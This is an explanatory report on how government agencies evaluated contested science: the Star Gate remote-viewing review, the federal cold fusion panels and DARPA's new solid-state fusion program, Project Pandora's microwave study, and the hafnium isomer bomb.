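| Photographs against video clips, with and without a "sender" looking at the target | 200 | 0.12 | 4% |
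| Sending a coded message | 40 | −0.07 | 66% |
| Three beginners with ordinary photographs | 24 | 0.09 | 33% |
| Viewing during lucid dreams | 21 | 0.37 | 5% |
| Viewing while a machine recorded brain waves | 70 | 0.30 | 0.6% |
| Photographs against a narrower range of video clips | 90 | 0.55 | About 1 in 11 million |

The average effect size over all 445 trials is 0.23, equivalent to an average rank of about 2.67 instead of the 3 expected by chance. Luck would produce a result that good only about once in two million tries. The last experiment accounts for nearly half of the total effect. Without it, the average falls to 0.15, which is much less striking but still hard to put down to luck, since a result that good would occur by chance about once in 400 tries.

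### What Utts and Hyman disagreed about

Utts concluded that psychic functioning was real by the standards of any other science. Her main argument was that results were consistent across laboratories. Two experienced viewers had average effect sizes of 0.35 and 0.34 at SAIC, close to the 0.385 that six experts, including these two, had averaged at Stanford. She also cited "ganzfeld" experiments, in which a person in a mildly altered state tries to pick the target from four choices. Four laboratories had reported 217 correct choices in 650 sessions, or 33%, where guessing would give 25%. If flaws or fraud explained all this, she argued, different flaws in different laboratories would have to produce effects of about the same size. She considered further attempts at proof a waste of money and wanted researchers to study how the ability worked.

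Hyman agreed that luck was unlikely to explain the results and that SAIC had removed the obvious flaws of the Stanford work. He admitted that he could not name a flaw that would explain the results, but he objected that the experiments had too much in common. They came from one laboratory and largely reused the same viewers and photographs. As he understood it, May, the director of the research, was also the judge in all of them.

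May did the judging himself because he knew the viewers' habits and could allow for them, for example if one tended to say "bridge" for anything on water. But then a good score might reflect May's skill at reading descriptions, or some subtle cue, as much as anything the viewer had perceived. Six experiments with the same judge could all share this flaw.

Hyman also thought that the results agreed with one another less than Utts claimed. The best-known series of ganzfeld experiments had succeeded with video clips and not with still pictures, while SAIC's first experiment found the reverse. In the raw ganzfeld data, he found that people did better than chance only on targets that the experimenters had already used. One might expect that pattern if something about a used target helped people identify it, though the pattern does not prove a flaw.

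Earlier cases also supported him. In the late nineteenth century, psychic researchers in London considered a pair of telepathy performers beyond suspicion until one of them confessed and explained the tricks. In the twentieth century, parapsychologists relied on Samuel Soal's experiments for years before one of them discovered how he had cheated.

Hyman demanded an effect that any student could reproduce, but Utts reasonably replied that a real effect can be too weak to detect in a small study. The study that linked aspirin to fewer heart attacks followed more than 22,000 men, and it would have missed the benefit with a tenth as many. She was also right that any experiment can be accused of having flaws nobody has yet identified. But her case depended on the separate results being independent, which was doubtful for the program's own experiments because they shared a judge.

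Settling this part of the dispute would have taken little work. Utts and Hyman agreed that the next step was to give the existing descriptions to other judges who did not know the targets. If the results held up, another laboratory could repeat the experiments. About 120 trials would detect an effect of 0.23 four times out of five at the usual 5% level, and SAIC had already run almost four times as many.

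Mumford and colleagues concluded that the experiments had found a statistically significant anomaly but had not shown that a paranormal ability caused it.

### What the clients got

To judge whether Star Gate was useful, the evaluators interviewed seven representatives of the agencies that used it, three viewers and the program's manager. The agencies had asked, for example, where a meeting would take place, what a person was doing or whether a suspect was a spy. Usually three viewers worked on a question separately, and the agency received a report of three or four pages.

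The clients described the reports as vague, often wrong about specifics and inconsistent with one another. In the spying case, the client made four requests and gave the viewers more information each time, once including the suspect's name. The viewers never mentioned the large money transfers that the client already knew about and thought would be uppermost in the suspect's mind.

Clients had also scored the reports on 40 assignments from 1994 and 1995. Accuracy averaged 3.0 on a scale from 1 (best) to 6 (worst). Value averaged 3.5 on a similar five-point scale, and none of the 100 value scores was a 1. Thirteen accuracy scores were 1s, but an analyst who reviewed them for the evaluation discounted all but four. Some of the discounted scores were for reports on subjects that were in the news at the time. Another went to a viewer who had described a crowded place with "lots of animals". The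 site was a prison, and the client explained that a prisoner had been feeding a cat.

That client was unusually easy to please because of how his organization ran its tests. Its staff went to the hidden sites as beacons and then scored the reports themselves. All of them agreed that someone who had not been to the site would have given lower marks. Hyman calls this subjective validation, in which people who know the right answer find it in almost any rich description. He cited the psychologists David Marks and Richard Kammann, who had tried to repeat the Stanford experiments. Their judge matched the descriptions to the wrong places and was astonished by how well they fitted, until he learned of his mistake.

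The viewers told the interviewers that they sometimes changed their written reports to fit known facts about a target, and that earlier managers had too. This means that an accurate report is not evidence of remote viewing, and it casts doubt on some of the program's famous successes, though an intelligence officer might see the changes as sensible editing.

### The defenders' objections

May and Puthoff publicly disputed the evaluation's conclusions the next year, according to the Society for Scientific Exploration's *Former Directors Dispute Conclusions of Government ESP Program Review by CIA* (1996). In *The American-Institutes-for-Research Review of the Department of Defense Star Gate Program* (1996), May accused the CIA of predetermining the verdict on usefulness by limiting which research and operations the evaluators could consider.

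This charge is weak when applied to the research. The evaluators asked May to list the studies he thought gave the strongest evidence, and the whole panel examined them. They also interviewed him, and Utts had unlimited access to him. Her strongly favorable review appears in full in the evaluation.

The charge is stronger for the operations. The evaluators interviewed only people who were involved when the program stopped in the spring of 1995, because they thought older memories would be unreliable and hard to check. That left out most of the program's history, including the early cases its supporters found most convincing. Yet the evaluators wrote that no remote viewing report had "ever" guided an intelligence operation, which their interviews support only for the last few years. Even in those years, one organization had put some of the viewers' material into packages for its field officers,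 and nobody had tracked what happened to it.

Critics can also point to the choice of evaluators. Goslin had overseen the 1988 review, and Hyman had served on its panel. On the other side, Utts had helped write the Stanford program's analysis of its experiments. The evaluation was also fast. Utts finished her review on September 1 and Hyman finished his on September 11. The American Institutes for Research's draft, *An Evaluation of the Remote Viewing Program* (1995), recommended on September 22 that the agencies stop using remote viewing.

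A biased or hurried evaluator could have left out successes, but could not easily have invented the clients' complaints. Some of the most damaging testimony came from people who wanted the program to work. The client with the spying case got nothing useful but was still "very positive" about the idea. The manager who believed in the phenomenon said his superiors would not pay for it without better evidence. May himself told the panel that only about 20% of what a viewer said was accurate, and that nobody could tell in advance which 20%.

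### Why usefulness decided it

The statistical dispute could have gone on indefinitely. Each positive experiment gave supporters a reason to ask for another, and Hyman could always answer that an unknown flaw might explain the result. But even if remote viewing had a 90% chance of being real, an agency would have no reason to buy reports that its officers could not act on.

SAIC's own experiments supported the same conclusion. In the coded-message test, the presence or absence of five features in each target encoded one of four messages, and the message could still be decoded if the viewer got one feature wrong. This task was much closer to what an intelligence officer needs than picking a photograph out of five, but viewers did no better than chance. In another experiment, three people guessed repeatedly which of two options a computer had chosen, and the computer combined each person's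 guesses into decisions. The best of them got 76 out of 100 decisions right but needed more than 21,000 guesses, and the other two did no better than chance.

Laboratory viewers also worked with a familiar set of pictures and usually saw the right answer after each session, feedback that many researchers believed they needed. A spy agency could provide neither, so Mumford and colleagues argued that even an undisputed laboratory effect would probably be useless in intelligence work.

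The CIA did not take over the program, and Star Gate ended in 1995. The evidence on its usefulness came from eleven interviews and a set of score sheets, which cost very little compared with two decades of experiments. Blind scoring would not have cost much more. Hyman suggested giving evaluators the wrong target half the time, without telling them, to see whether they rated the reports just as accurate. But the program did not formally ask its clients to score the reports until 1994, twenty-two years after the CIA first paid for the research.

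## How was cold fusion reviewed, and why is DARPA funding it again?

On March 23, 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton in England and Stanley Pons of the University of Utah announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar on a laboratory bench. The press called it cold fusion. Researchers now use the term low-energy nuclear reactions (LENR) for claimed nuclear reactions in solids near room temperature. As with remote viewing, the results were inconsistent. But Pons and Fleischmann had claimed a known physical process, and because fusion produces particles, other scientists could look for those as well as heat.

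Pons and Fleischmann placed two electrodes, one of them palladium, in heavy water, which contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen with a neutron in its nucleus. An electric current split the water, and the palladium absorbed deuterium. They reported unexplained heat equal to 5% to 111% of the electrical power they supplied, and argued that only a nuclear reaction could produce so much.

### Heat without neutrons

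When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they produce helium-3 and a neutron about half the time, and tritium (a radioactive form of hydrogen) and a proton the other half. About once in 10 million reactions they produce ordinary helium and a gamma ray. The average reaction releases about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules, so one watt of heat requires

1 ÷ (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² reactions per second.

A one-watt cell should therefore emit about 850 billion neutrons a second, enough to give someone a meter away more than a radiation worker's annual dose limit in under a minute. Pons and Fleischmann reported about a billionth of the neutrons expected from their heat measurements.

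Later checks did not confirm even those neutrons. The Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), the first federal review, recounts how physicists at MIT noticed that a peak in the Utah data was narrower than the detector could have recorded. Further exchanges between the two groups showed that the peak was an artifact. Other University of Utah scientists then monitored several cells in Pons's own laboratory for 67 hours and found no neutrons above the natural background.

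Defenders suggested that fusion inside palladium might favor the tritium reaction, which releases no neutrons directly. But the tritium nuclei would fly into the surrounding deuterium and set off further reactions, so each watt would still produce about 100 million neutrons a second. Others suggested that nearly all the reactions produced ordinary helium and passed their energy to the metal as heat. The metal would then have to make a rare reaction more than 10 trillion times more likely and suppress the gamma ray it normally emits. The helium should also have stayed in the electrodes, but nobody had reported finding any in those tested by then.

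The claim also conflicted with theory. Nuclei repel each other, and deuterium atoms in palladium are more than twice as far apart as they are in a molecule of deuterium gas. Even in the gas, physicists expect only about one fusion a year in a mass of deuterium equal to the Sun's.

The heat was easy to mismeasure. In an open cell, the gases from the split water escape and carry away energy, so the experimenter subtracts about 1.5 watts from the input power for each ampere of current. A cell running at 5 volts and 1 ampere draws 5 watts, and the experimenter expects 3.5 watts of heat. If a fifth of the gas recombines into water before it escapes, it releases 0.3 watts in the cell, which looks like excess heat equal to 6% of the input power. Most of the claimed excesses were considerably smaller than the 1.5-watt correction. Closed cells avoid this problem because they are designed to recombine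 all the gas, and most groups that used them reported no excess heat.

### The 1989 panel

In April 1989 Energy Secretary James Watkins asked the advisory board to assess the claim. The board assembled a panel of 23, mostly physicists, chemists and materials scientists, who worked for about six months and visited six laboratories. Five of the six had reported heat or neutrons, but the panel never saw a cell that a laboratory said was producing excess heat during the visit.

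*Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (Greco, 2021) says the panel counted 13 of 18 experiments as finding no excess heat. Each experiment in this count was a research group with published or submitted results, and some groups had tested ten or more cells. The panel also received unpublished reports, which were much more evenly divided.

| Groups reporting to the panel | Excess heat | No excess heat |
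| --- | --- | --- |
| Published or submitted results | 5 | 13 |
| Unpublished reports | 11 | 13 |

Neither row is a count of purely independent results. The five positive groups included Pons and Fleischmann's own and two at Texas A&M, where another group had announced a confirmation in April and retracted it when panel members visited in June. The thirteen negative groups included Mark Wrighton's at MIT, and Wrighton was on the panel.

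The panel had better evidence than the count of failed experiments. Proponents said these experiments had used the wrong palladium, too little current or too little time. But the groups reporting heat had used palladium from many sources, and some reported heat at currents far below those in failed experiments, or after only a few hours. When these groups sent complete cells or materials to other laboratories, those laboratories usually found no heat.

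Panel members could not explain occasional large bursts of heat. They acknowledged that they could not disprove every claim, since proponents could blame any failure on some unknown condition. They recommended against a special program or research center but favored modest support for focused experiments within existing budgets.

According to Physics Today, the president of the University of Utah had suggested that Congress provide $25 million to $40 million toward a $100 million cold fusion institute. A House subcommittee had agreed to move $5 million from conventional fusion research to cold fusion, but the full committee refused. In March 1990, Decker, the acting head of the Energy Department's research office, accepted the panel's report and its recommendations (Decker 1990).

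A second federal panel came to a very different conclusion. In October 1989 the engineering division of the National Science Foundation held a workshop whose members called themselves "upbeat, enthusiastic". They decided that the effects were real and could not be explained by equipment or human error, according to Anderson's *Clandestine NSF Panel Warms To Cold Fusion*. The foundation's own physicists and chemists vehemently opposed the meeting. Its sponsors tried to keep it secret and at first planned to bus the participants to an undisclosed location. The two panels judged the same young field within weeks of each other, so the choice of members probably explains much of the difference.

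### The 2004 review

In late 2003, a group of cold fusion researchers asked the Department of Energy to review the field again. In an interview for Physics Today's *DOE warms to cold fusion*, Decker, still an official at the department, agreed that there might be "some interesting science" but wanted to settle that question before anyone discussed applications.

This time the proponents wrote the case themselves and chose the results they considered most significant. According to the Department of Energy's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004), nine scientists had about a month to review the document by mail. Nine others spent one day, August 23, listening to six research groups that the proponents had picked. They had already received the first nine's anonymous comments, so the 18 opinions were not fully independent.

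The reviewers split about evenly on whether the cells produced excess power. Most of them, including believers, said that the effect was not repeatable and had not grown in more than a decade, although a real effect usually becomes larger or more reliable as experimenters learn to control it. Two-thirds of those who commented on the evidence for nuclear reactions were unconvinced, one was convinced and the rest were somewhat convinced. The proponents reported helium in 5 of 16 cells that had produced heat, but the amounts were barely above background and could have come from air leaking into the apparatus.

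One day was little time to review fifteen years of experiments, but the proponents had chosen both the evidence and the speakers, so the reviewers probably saw the field at its best. Most remained unconvinced. None recommended a federal program, but nearly all thought agencies should consider individual, well-designed proposals. They suggested studying deuterium-loaded metals with modern instruments and searching thin foils for fusion particles. Several added that more experiments like those already done were unlikely to teach much.

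### Navy laboratories and a favorable forecast

A few Navy scientists had kept working on cold fusion with little money or attention. At China Lake, a Navy weapons laboratory in California, Melvin Miles led one of the thirteen groups that reported no excess heat in 1989. By 1996 he was reporting unexplained power that correlated with helium production. In San Diego, researchers at the Navy's SPAWAR laboratory deposited palladium and deuterium onto an electrode together, which loads the metal with deuterium quickly. They looked for particles using a plastic that records their tracks.

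DARPA had also paid for SRI International, the former Stanford Research Institute, to try to repeat a result from an Israeli company, Energetics. The company had reported that one cell produced up to 34 watts from less than 1 watt of input, in an episode lasting about 14 hours. *New Physical Effects in Metal Deuterides* (McKubre and Tanzella, 2007) describes the test. Cells built in Israel went to California, where Energetics' scientists first ran them with their own software. SRI's staff took over only when those scientists were satisfied, and then switched to SRI's own data system to check for a hidden error. This is a sensible way to learn a delicate technique, but it is not independent replication, because any flaw in the cells would also have affected SRI's results.

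The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Technology Forecast* (November 2009) was much more favorable. It expresses "high confidence" that LENR could revolutionize energy production and storage if it can produce nuclear energy at room temperature. A skeptic could agree, because the claim concerns only the benefit if the effect is real. The analysts noted that the American military is the largest user of liquid fuel for transportation and compared the possible change to the switch from horses to gasoline.

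They wrote that scientists were beginning to accept the research as "reproducible and legitimate". The five named contributors included Pamela Mosier-Boss of SPAWAR and Michael McKubre of SRI, whose own experiments were among the evidence. McKubre had also sent positive results to the 1989 panel, helped write the proponents' case in 2004 and led DARPA's replication attempt, so his involvement in all four did not amount to four independent endorsements.

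The analysts also warned that a foreign team might surprise the United States by succeeding first, because foreign scientists had access to much of the American data and several countries were spending more on the subject. But the same openness made a surprise less likely, because American researchers attended the same conferences and could see what the foreign teams were doing. Still, warning is the analysts' job, and they did mention that much skepticism remained.

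The House Armed Services Committee was still quoting the forecast in May 2016, when it cited "recent positive developments" and told the Pentagon to provide a briefing. The Naval Research Laboratory surveyed the literature published since 2004, and the Department of Defense's *Briefing on Low-Energy Nuclear Reactions (LENR) Research* calls increasing investment "premature". SPAWAR's tracks looked very different from those made by known neutron sources, and its project had ended in 2012. When SRI and an Italian government agency tested identically prepared samples from the same batch, half the trials produced no excess heat, and the amounts in the others varied by 500%.

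The survey also covered a Mitsubishi experiment in which one element supposedly turned into another. The 2009 analysts had featured this experiment. The Naval Research Laboratory failed to reproduce it that year, but a Japanese group later reported success.

### Fusion with a beam

Google began funding cold fusion research in 2015 and had spent $10 million by 2019, when its team reported no evidence of the kind of fusion Pons and Fleischmann had claimed. According to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *U.S. Navy researchers dive into cold fusion debate* (2021), the study helped persuade a Navy laboratory at Indian Head, Maryland, to recruit other Navy, Army and civilian laboratories for its own experiments. In February 2023 ARPA-E, the Energy Department's agency for high-risk research, announced $10 million for eight projects to "break the stalemate", as Nuclear News' *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or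 debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions* (2023) reported. ARPA-E (2025) describes a $1.15 million award to Texas Tech University that includes looking for nuclear particles on behalf of the other teams, which gives any team that thinks it has found fusion an outside check on its detectors.

The best-known results since then come from firing deuterium at metal that already contains deuterium. Physicists have known since the 1930s that this causes fusion, and the new work is about how much the metal helps. In August 2025 Curtis Berlinguette's group at the University of British Columbia reported in *Nature* that using electrolysis to push more deuterium into a palladium target raised the fusion rate by an average of 15%. The device produced about a billionth of a watt from 15 watts of input, according to Nature Asia. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium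 target* (2025) quotes Berlinguette calling the result the first clear experimental link between electrochemistry and fusion science.

The second result, which had ARPA-E funding, appeared in *Nature Communications* in July 2026. The preprint, *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* (Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues, 2025), describes experiments with palladium and titanium foils a quarter of a millimeter thick. Electrolysis loaded deuterium from one side while a deuterium beam struck the other, and separate detectors counted protons and neutrons. The experimenters then lowered the collision energy from 6.5 to 0.25 kiloelectronvolts (keV).

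Fusion should all but vanish over that range, because slower nuclei are far less likely to get past their mutual repulsion. A metal's electrons partly cancel this repulsion, an effect called screening. Physicists treat it as extra collision energy:

effective energy = collision energy + screening energy.

For palladium loaded by beam and electrolysis together, the measurements above 2.5 keV fit a screening energy of 1.7 keV. This raises the effective energy of a 6.5 keV collision by about a quarter, but makes a 0.25 keV collision behave like one nearly eight times as energetic, so screening should matter most at the lowest energies. Below about 2.5 keV, the fusion rate stopped falling as the collision energy decreased, whereas screening should only have slowed the fall. At the lowest energy, the rate was more than 10¹⁸ times the prediction for bare nuclei and nearly a billion times the prediction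 with screening.

The first of those ratios is so large mainly because the prediction for bare nuclei is almost zero. The absolute rate is still far too small for energy production. It is also so low that beam purity matters, since a few ions with more energy than intended could account for much of the fusion at the low end. Konrad Czerski's group at the University of Szczecin in Poland had already seen something similar with a different technique, which is one reason to take the plateau seriously. In Physics World's *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils*, Czerski calls the American result an independent confirmation but notes that the two groups agree on palladium and not on titanium.

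None of this confirms the 1989 claim that electrolysis alone produced watts of heat. Karahadian and colleagues counted individual particles, and when they ran the electrolysis without the beam, the proton signal fell to background. Even their weakest collisions had about 10,000 times the typical energy of an atom at room temperature. The narrower claim that a metal can greatly increase fusion at low collision energies now has good support. It revises one conclusion of the 1989 panel, which had seen nothing in the known behavior of deuterium to suggest that palladium or titanium made fusion more likely.

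Czerski thinks the plateau comes from deuterium fusing at ordinary thermal energies, which would bring the result closer to cold fusion. The American team suspects unusually strong screening in the damaged surface of the foil. If Czerski is right, it is unclear why the protons disappeared when the beam was off, though perhaps the beam has to prepare the metal first. An experiment that produced fusion without a deuterium beam would largely settle the question.

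### What DARPA is paying to find out

DARPA is now asking for that experiment. On December 30, 2025, it issued a solicitation, *Mechanisms for Amplification of fusion Reaction Rates in Solids (MARRS)* (2025), inviting proposals for a three-year program of the same name. Conventional fusion reactors will probably make sense only as large power stations, whereas fusion in a solid might run a portable generator for troops far from a fuel supply. The program's public page, DARPA's *Exploring Advances in Solid State Fusion*, calls 1989 a "fiasco" but repeats the long-shot argument that the potential benefits make it critical to national security to know whether the effect is real.

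The rules address the main weaknesses of the earlier work. Teams must detect particles, and heat alone does not count. They must predict their fusion rates from a model that an experiment could disprove. They may use deuterium beams for comparison but not as the main trigger, so they cannot simply scale up the experiments that inspired the program. Lasers and beams of other particles are allowed.

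Each go/no-go gate is a number of fusion reactions per second in each gram of material. Since one watt takes 1.7 × 10¹² reactions per second, the heat at each gate is easy to work out. At the final one it is

10⁶ ÷ (1.7 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ watts per gram,

or a little over half a microwatt.

| Point in the program | Reactions per second per gram | Heat per gram | Material needed for 1 watt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
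| Start | About 0.1 | 0.06 trillionths of a watt | 17 million metric tons |
| Month 12 | 100 | 60 trillionths of a watt | 17,000 metric tons |
| Month 16 | 1,000 | 0.6 billionths of a watt | 1,700 metric tons |
| Month 34 | 1,000,000 | 0.6 millionths of a watt | 1.7 metric tons |
| Small-scale power generation | 1.7 trillion | 1 watt | 1 gram |

Even if the program fully succeeds and raises the fusion rate ten-million-fold, the rate will still be 1.7 million times too low for useful power. Based on the sensitivities in the program manager's slides, *Mechanisms for Amplification of fusion Reaction Rates in Solids (MARRS)* (Schenkel, 2026), the heat produced even at the final gate would be about a thousandth of what a heat measurement can detect. The final report must therefore either describe a combination of methods that could reach about a trillion reactions per second per gram or identify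 the physical limit that prevents it.

A portable neutron source is a much nearer goal. DARPA puts the useful level for inspecting materials at a million neutrons a second. About half of all deuterium fusions release a neutron, so two grams at the final rate would produce enough. Berkeley Lab, where the 2026 beam experiments took place, lists cargo screening and medical imaging as possible uses for better neutron generators.

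The gates' weakness is that they measure how much fusion occurs but not how much energy goes in. In response to a proposer's question, DARPA's *MARRS Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) allows "brute force" if the proposal addresses the trigger's efficiency and the potential for scaling up. Producing more energy than the device consumes is a long-term vision, not a requirement. A team could therefore pass by putting more energy into its sample, and learn little about whether the metal can do more to promote fusion.

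Another concern is that Thomas Schenkel, the program manager who judges success, co-authored both the 2025 *Nature* paper and the 2026 paper on the plateau. He knows the measurements and their pitfalls better than almost anyone, but his reputation depends partly on whether the effect grows. The listed milestones include reports and slide presentations from the teams but no replication by an outside laboratory. Adding one before the month-16 decision would be a cheap safeguard.

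Even the first gate is demanding. In 1989 one group ran an ordinary palladium cell for 13 days without a beam and concluded that any fusion occurred at a rate below 0.002 reactions per second per cubic centimeter, or under 0.0002 per second per gram. Within a year, MARRS teams must reach a rate roughly 600,000 times that limit, using something other than a deuterium beam to set off the reactions.

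DARPA planned to start work on September 1, 2026. It gave no figure when proposers asked about a typical award, and as of December 1 its program page listed no teams or awards. If work began on schedule, the first gate is at the end of August 2027, the decision on which teams continue comes around the end of that year, and the final demonstration is due in mid-2029.

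## When has fear of a rival taken the place of evidence?

Supporters of psychic research and cold fusion cited foreign competition as one of several reasons to fund more experiments. In a few other programs, it was almost the only reason.

### Microwaves at the Moscow embassy

In 1953 American officials discovered that someone was aiming microwaves at the rear wall of their embassy in Moscow. A State Department cable, *Moscow Signal Press Guidance* (1972), puts the beam's strength at around 0.004 milliwatts per square centimeter, below both the Soviet safety limit of 0.01 and the American limit of 10. But Soviet scientists had reported that microwaves too weak to heat the body could still harm it, and the signal varied in a complicated way that nobody could explain. One theory was that "the Soviets knew something we didn't know", Weinberger told Yahoo News (Isikoff, *How a Soviet plot to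 beam the U.S. Embassy with microwaves*, 2022).

By October 1965 the White House had ordered an investigation. ARPA (now DARPA) took on the question of what the radiation might do to people. The *Justification Memorandum for Project PANDORA* (1965) describes a plan to expose trained monkeys to a copy of the signal and watch for changes in their behavior or health.

Richard Cesaro, who ran the work at ARPA, reported on it two years later in *Project BIZARRE* (1967). The imitation signal seemed to disrupt the monkeys' performance after 10 to 19 days at 4 to 5 milliwatts per square centimeter, and Cesaro claimed effects at strengths down to 1 milliwatt. Below that, the monkeys worked normally. New measurements at the embassy had never exceeded 0.05 milliwatts per square centimeter. By Cesaro's own figures, the weakest radiation with any claimed effect was 20 times as strong as the most anyone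 had measured in the building. He nevertheless proposed studying, with weapons in mind, whether weak microwaves could exert "a degree of control on human behavior".

In May 1969 the project's scientific advisers discussed secret tests that would expose eight people to roughly a thousand times the usual strength of the Moscow beam. According to *Minutes of Pandora Meeting of May 12 1969* (1969), they considered one design that assumed the signal had an effect and another that left the question open. They chose the first, partly because it needed fewer subjects. ARPA did not go ahead with the tests.

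That October a reviewer spent about eight hours on the monkey data, which Major James McIlwain, an Army scientist, had reorganized. *Review of Project Pandora Experiments* (1969) reports no evidence that the signal had changed the animals' behavior. The main experiments had exposed only four trained monkeys to the signal, seven times in all. The experimenters had made just one comparison run with steady microwaves, years earlier. The food-pellet dispensers kept breaking down, and most of the declines in performance were either very small or came the day after a serious equipment failure.

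Someone could have done the same day's work in 1967, before Cesaro wrote about weapons. DARPA (1977) told a Senate committee chairman that Pandora had ended in March 1970 and had cost $4,615,000, roughly $40 million in today's money.

Most people who have studied the beam now think the Soviets used it to activate hidden listening devices. This explanation was available from the start, because in the early 1950s Americans had found a microwave-powered bug inside a carved Great Seal of the United States, a gift to their ambassador in Moscow.

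ARPA had good reason to find out whether diplomats were safe, and Weinberger considers the research reasonable because scientists then knew little about the biological effects of microwaves. The 1969 reviewer also wanted the research to continue in another form, because without reliable safety limits a public scare might force the military to shut down its radars. But a safety study mainly needed to test exposures like those in the embassy, and Cesaro already had results at that strength when he proposed weapons research.

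### Warp drive for the Defense Intelligence Agency

From 2007 to 2012 the Defense Intelligence Agency spent $22 million on the Advanced Aerospace Threat Identification Program. Aftergood (2019) says in *More Light on Black Program to Track UFOs* that the program apparently began at the request of Harry Reid, then the Senate majority leader, and that most of the money went to one of Reid's Nevada constituents. The agency later released the titles of 38 research papers it had paid for, including "Traversable Wormholes, Stargates, and Negative Energy" and others on warp drive and invisibility cloaking. If the papers had been the program's only product, each would have cost about $580,000.

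Aftergood, who wrote about government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, thought many of the subjects lay well beyond current science. He reports no foreign warp drive that could have worried the agency. A physicist could have explained in an afternoon that theorists' designs for warp drives and wormholes generally require large amounts of negative energy, that nobody knows how to produce it on that scale, and that a rival would need several discoveries in basic physics before it had anything to build.

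A paper about stargates contains no measurement for another laboratory to repeat, so it could hardly have led the agency to start a larger program or to rule one out. This weakens the case for the papers as a way to keep watch on distant possibilities, even though they were cheap compared with a weapon.

### The hafnium bomb

The hafnium bomb at least began with an experiment. A nucleus can hold extra energy, which it usually releases as gamma rays within a tiny fraction of a second. A nuclear isomer holds the energy much longer, often because its spin is very different from that of the lower-energy states it could fall into. The hafnium-178 isomer has 16 units of spin, while ordinary hafnium-178 has none. Nuclei shed that much spin so slowly that half of any sample is left after 31 years. Each isomer nucleus stores about 2.45 million electronvolts (MeV).

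A bomb would have to release that energy all at once. In triggered decay, an X-ray would lift the nucleus to a slightly higher level, from which it could quickly fall to its lowest level. If a single X-ray of 0.01 MeV could do this, the nucleus would release about 245 times the X-ray's energy.

Carl Collins's group in Texas aimed a dental X-ray machine at less than a microgram of the hafnium isomer. According to Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004), the group reported a few percent more gamma rays at two energies. The increase was less than three standard deviations above background, and it implied that hafnium nuclei absorbed X-rays about a million times more readily than theory allowed. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, saw that counts had fallen at almost as many gamma-ray energies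 as they had risen, as one would expect from noise.

Shortly afterward, as Zimmerman recalls in *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb*, the Defense Intelligence Agency briefed him on isomers because he was about to become chief scientist of the government's arms control agency. The briefers told him that Russia had shown interest in isomers. Russia also had a large, expensive "enigma site" whose purpose American intelligence did not know, and the briefers inferred that the Russians were probably developing isomers there. But the site was almost no evidence of such a program, because Russia had plenty of secret facilities, and some of them would have puzzled American analysts whether or not anyone there was studying hafnium.

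Zimmerman also heard that a five-pound hafnium grenade might explode with the force of two kilotons of TNT. But at about 300 kilograms of TNT per gram, five pounds (2,270 grams) of the pure isomer would yield only about 0.7 kilotons, even if every nucleus decayed. The grenade would also have been far too radioactive to hold, and no soldier could have thrown it far enough to survive. Proponents later reduced the estimate to two tons.

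#### The reviews and the repeats

Zimmerman did not want to reject hafnium on instinct, so once in government he used a small State Department research budget to hire JASON. He asked its scientists whether Collins had demonstrated the effect, whether known physics could explain it, and whether anyone could make the isomer in useful quantities within 20 years. They answered no to all three. They called the experiment "inconclusive, at best" and recommended a decisive test with a much stronger X-ray source.

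Physicists from the Livermore, Los Alamos and Argonne national laboratories ran the test with Energy Department money. Their X-ray beam was more than 100,000 times as intense as the dental machine's, so they expected an enormous signal if Collins was right. They saw no signal, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported in *Physicists Challenge Reports of Accelerated Decay of Nuclear Excited State* (2001).

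Collins objected that aluminum in their target had blocked the low-energy X-rays that did the triggering. The objection was fair, and in 2002 the physicists answered it by using a target made of thin layers of hafnium on beryllium, which let in X-rays of much lower energy. They again found no triggering. Collins then said that the new target contained too little of the isomer. James Carroll, a co-author of the original paper who had left the collaboration, also looked for triggering with new colleagues and found none.

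*An Assessment of Nuclear Isomers as an Energy Storage Medium* (Hartouni, 2008) compares the two sides' figures for how readily a nucleus absorbs X-rays. Physicists express this as a target area multiplied by the range of X-ray energies that work. Collins's result implied a value of 10⁻²¹ cm² keV, but the first Argonne test showed that it could be no more than 10⁻²⁷, a million times smaller. Hartouni calculated that in a device with Collins's value, an X-ray of 10,000 electronvolts would release about 1,000 electronvolts on average, a loss of 90%. With the Argonne limit, it would release no more than a hundredth of one electronvolt.

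Collins's later experiments in Japan led to the same conclusion about usefulness. His team reported a stronger signal there and estimated that about one in 600 of the X-rays absorbed in a particular way triggered a decay. Zimmerman gives the energy of each as 0.011 MeV, so the cost of one decay would be at least

600 × 0.011 MeV = 6.6 MeV,

to release 2.45 MeV. William Herrmannsfeldt, a Stanford physicist on one of DARPA's own panels, allowed for impure hafnium and wasted X-rays and put the cost at 16 MeV.

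A chain reaction, in which gamma rays from one decay trigger the next, could in principle escape this limit. But Herrmannsfeldt calculated that the hafnium would absorb or scatter too many gamma rays for the reaction to sustain itself. JASON had said that even if the reaction could sustain itself, the isomer's ordinary radioactivity would start it too early and the bomb would fizzle.

#### What DARPA did with the answers

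In September 2002 the Institute for Defense Analyses concluded that Collins's original paper "was flawed and should not have passed peer review". A few months later DARPA set up a panel to study how to manufacture the isomer in quantity.

The panel invited Collins to its first meeting. Herrmannsfeldt begged the chairman, Ehsan Khan, to invite someone from the Argonne team too, but Khan refused because it would be "too disruptive". In August 2003 Herrmannsfeldt, four other panelists and several prominent outside physicists asked for an independent review of the evidence before any more work on applications, but they had not got one by May 2004.

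Weinberger identifies two more mistakes. DARPA never paid an independent group to repeat the 1998 experiment, and it funded only experimenters who had taken part in the original work. It also tied the program to that one experiment, although there are other isomers and other ways to study them. Physicists agree, for example, that 2.8 MeV X-rays can trigger an isomer of tantalum, though they know of no practical use for it. If DARPA had really feared a foreign isomer weapon, it should have wanted to study the whole field.

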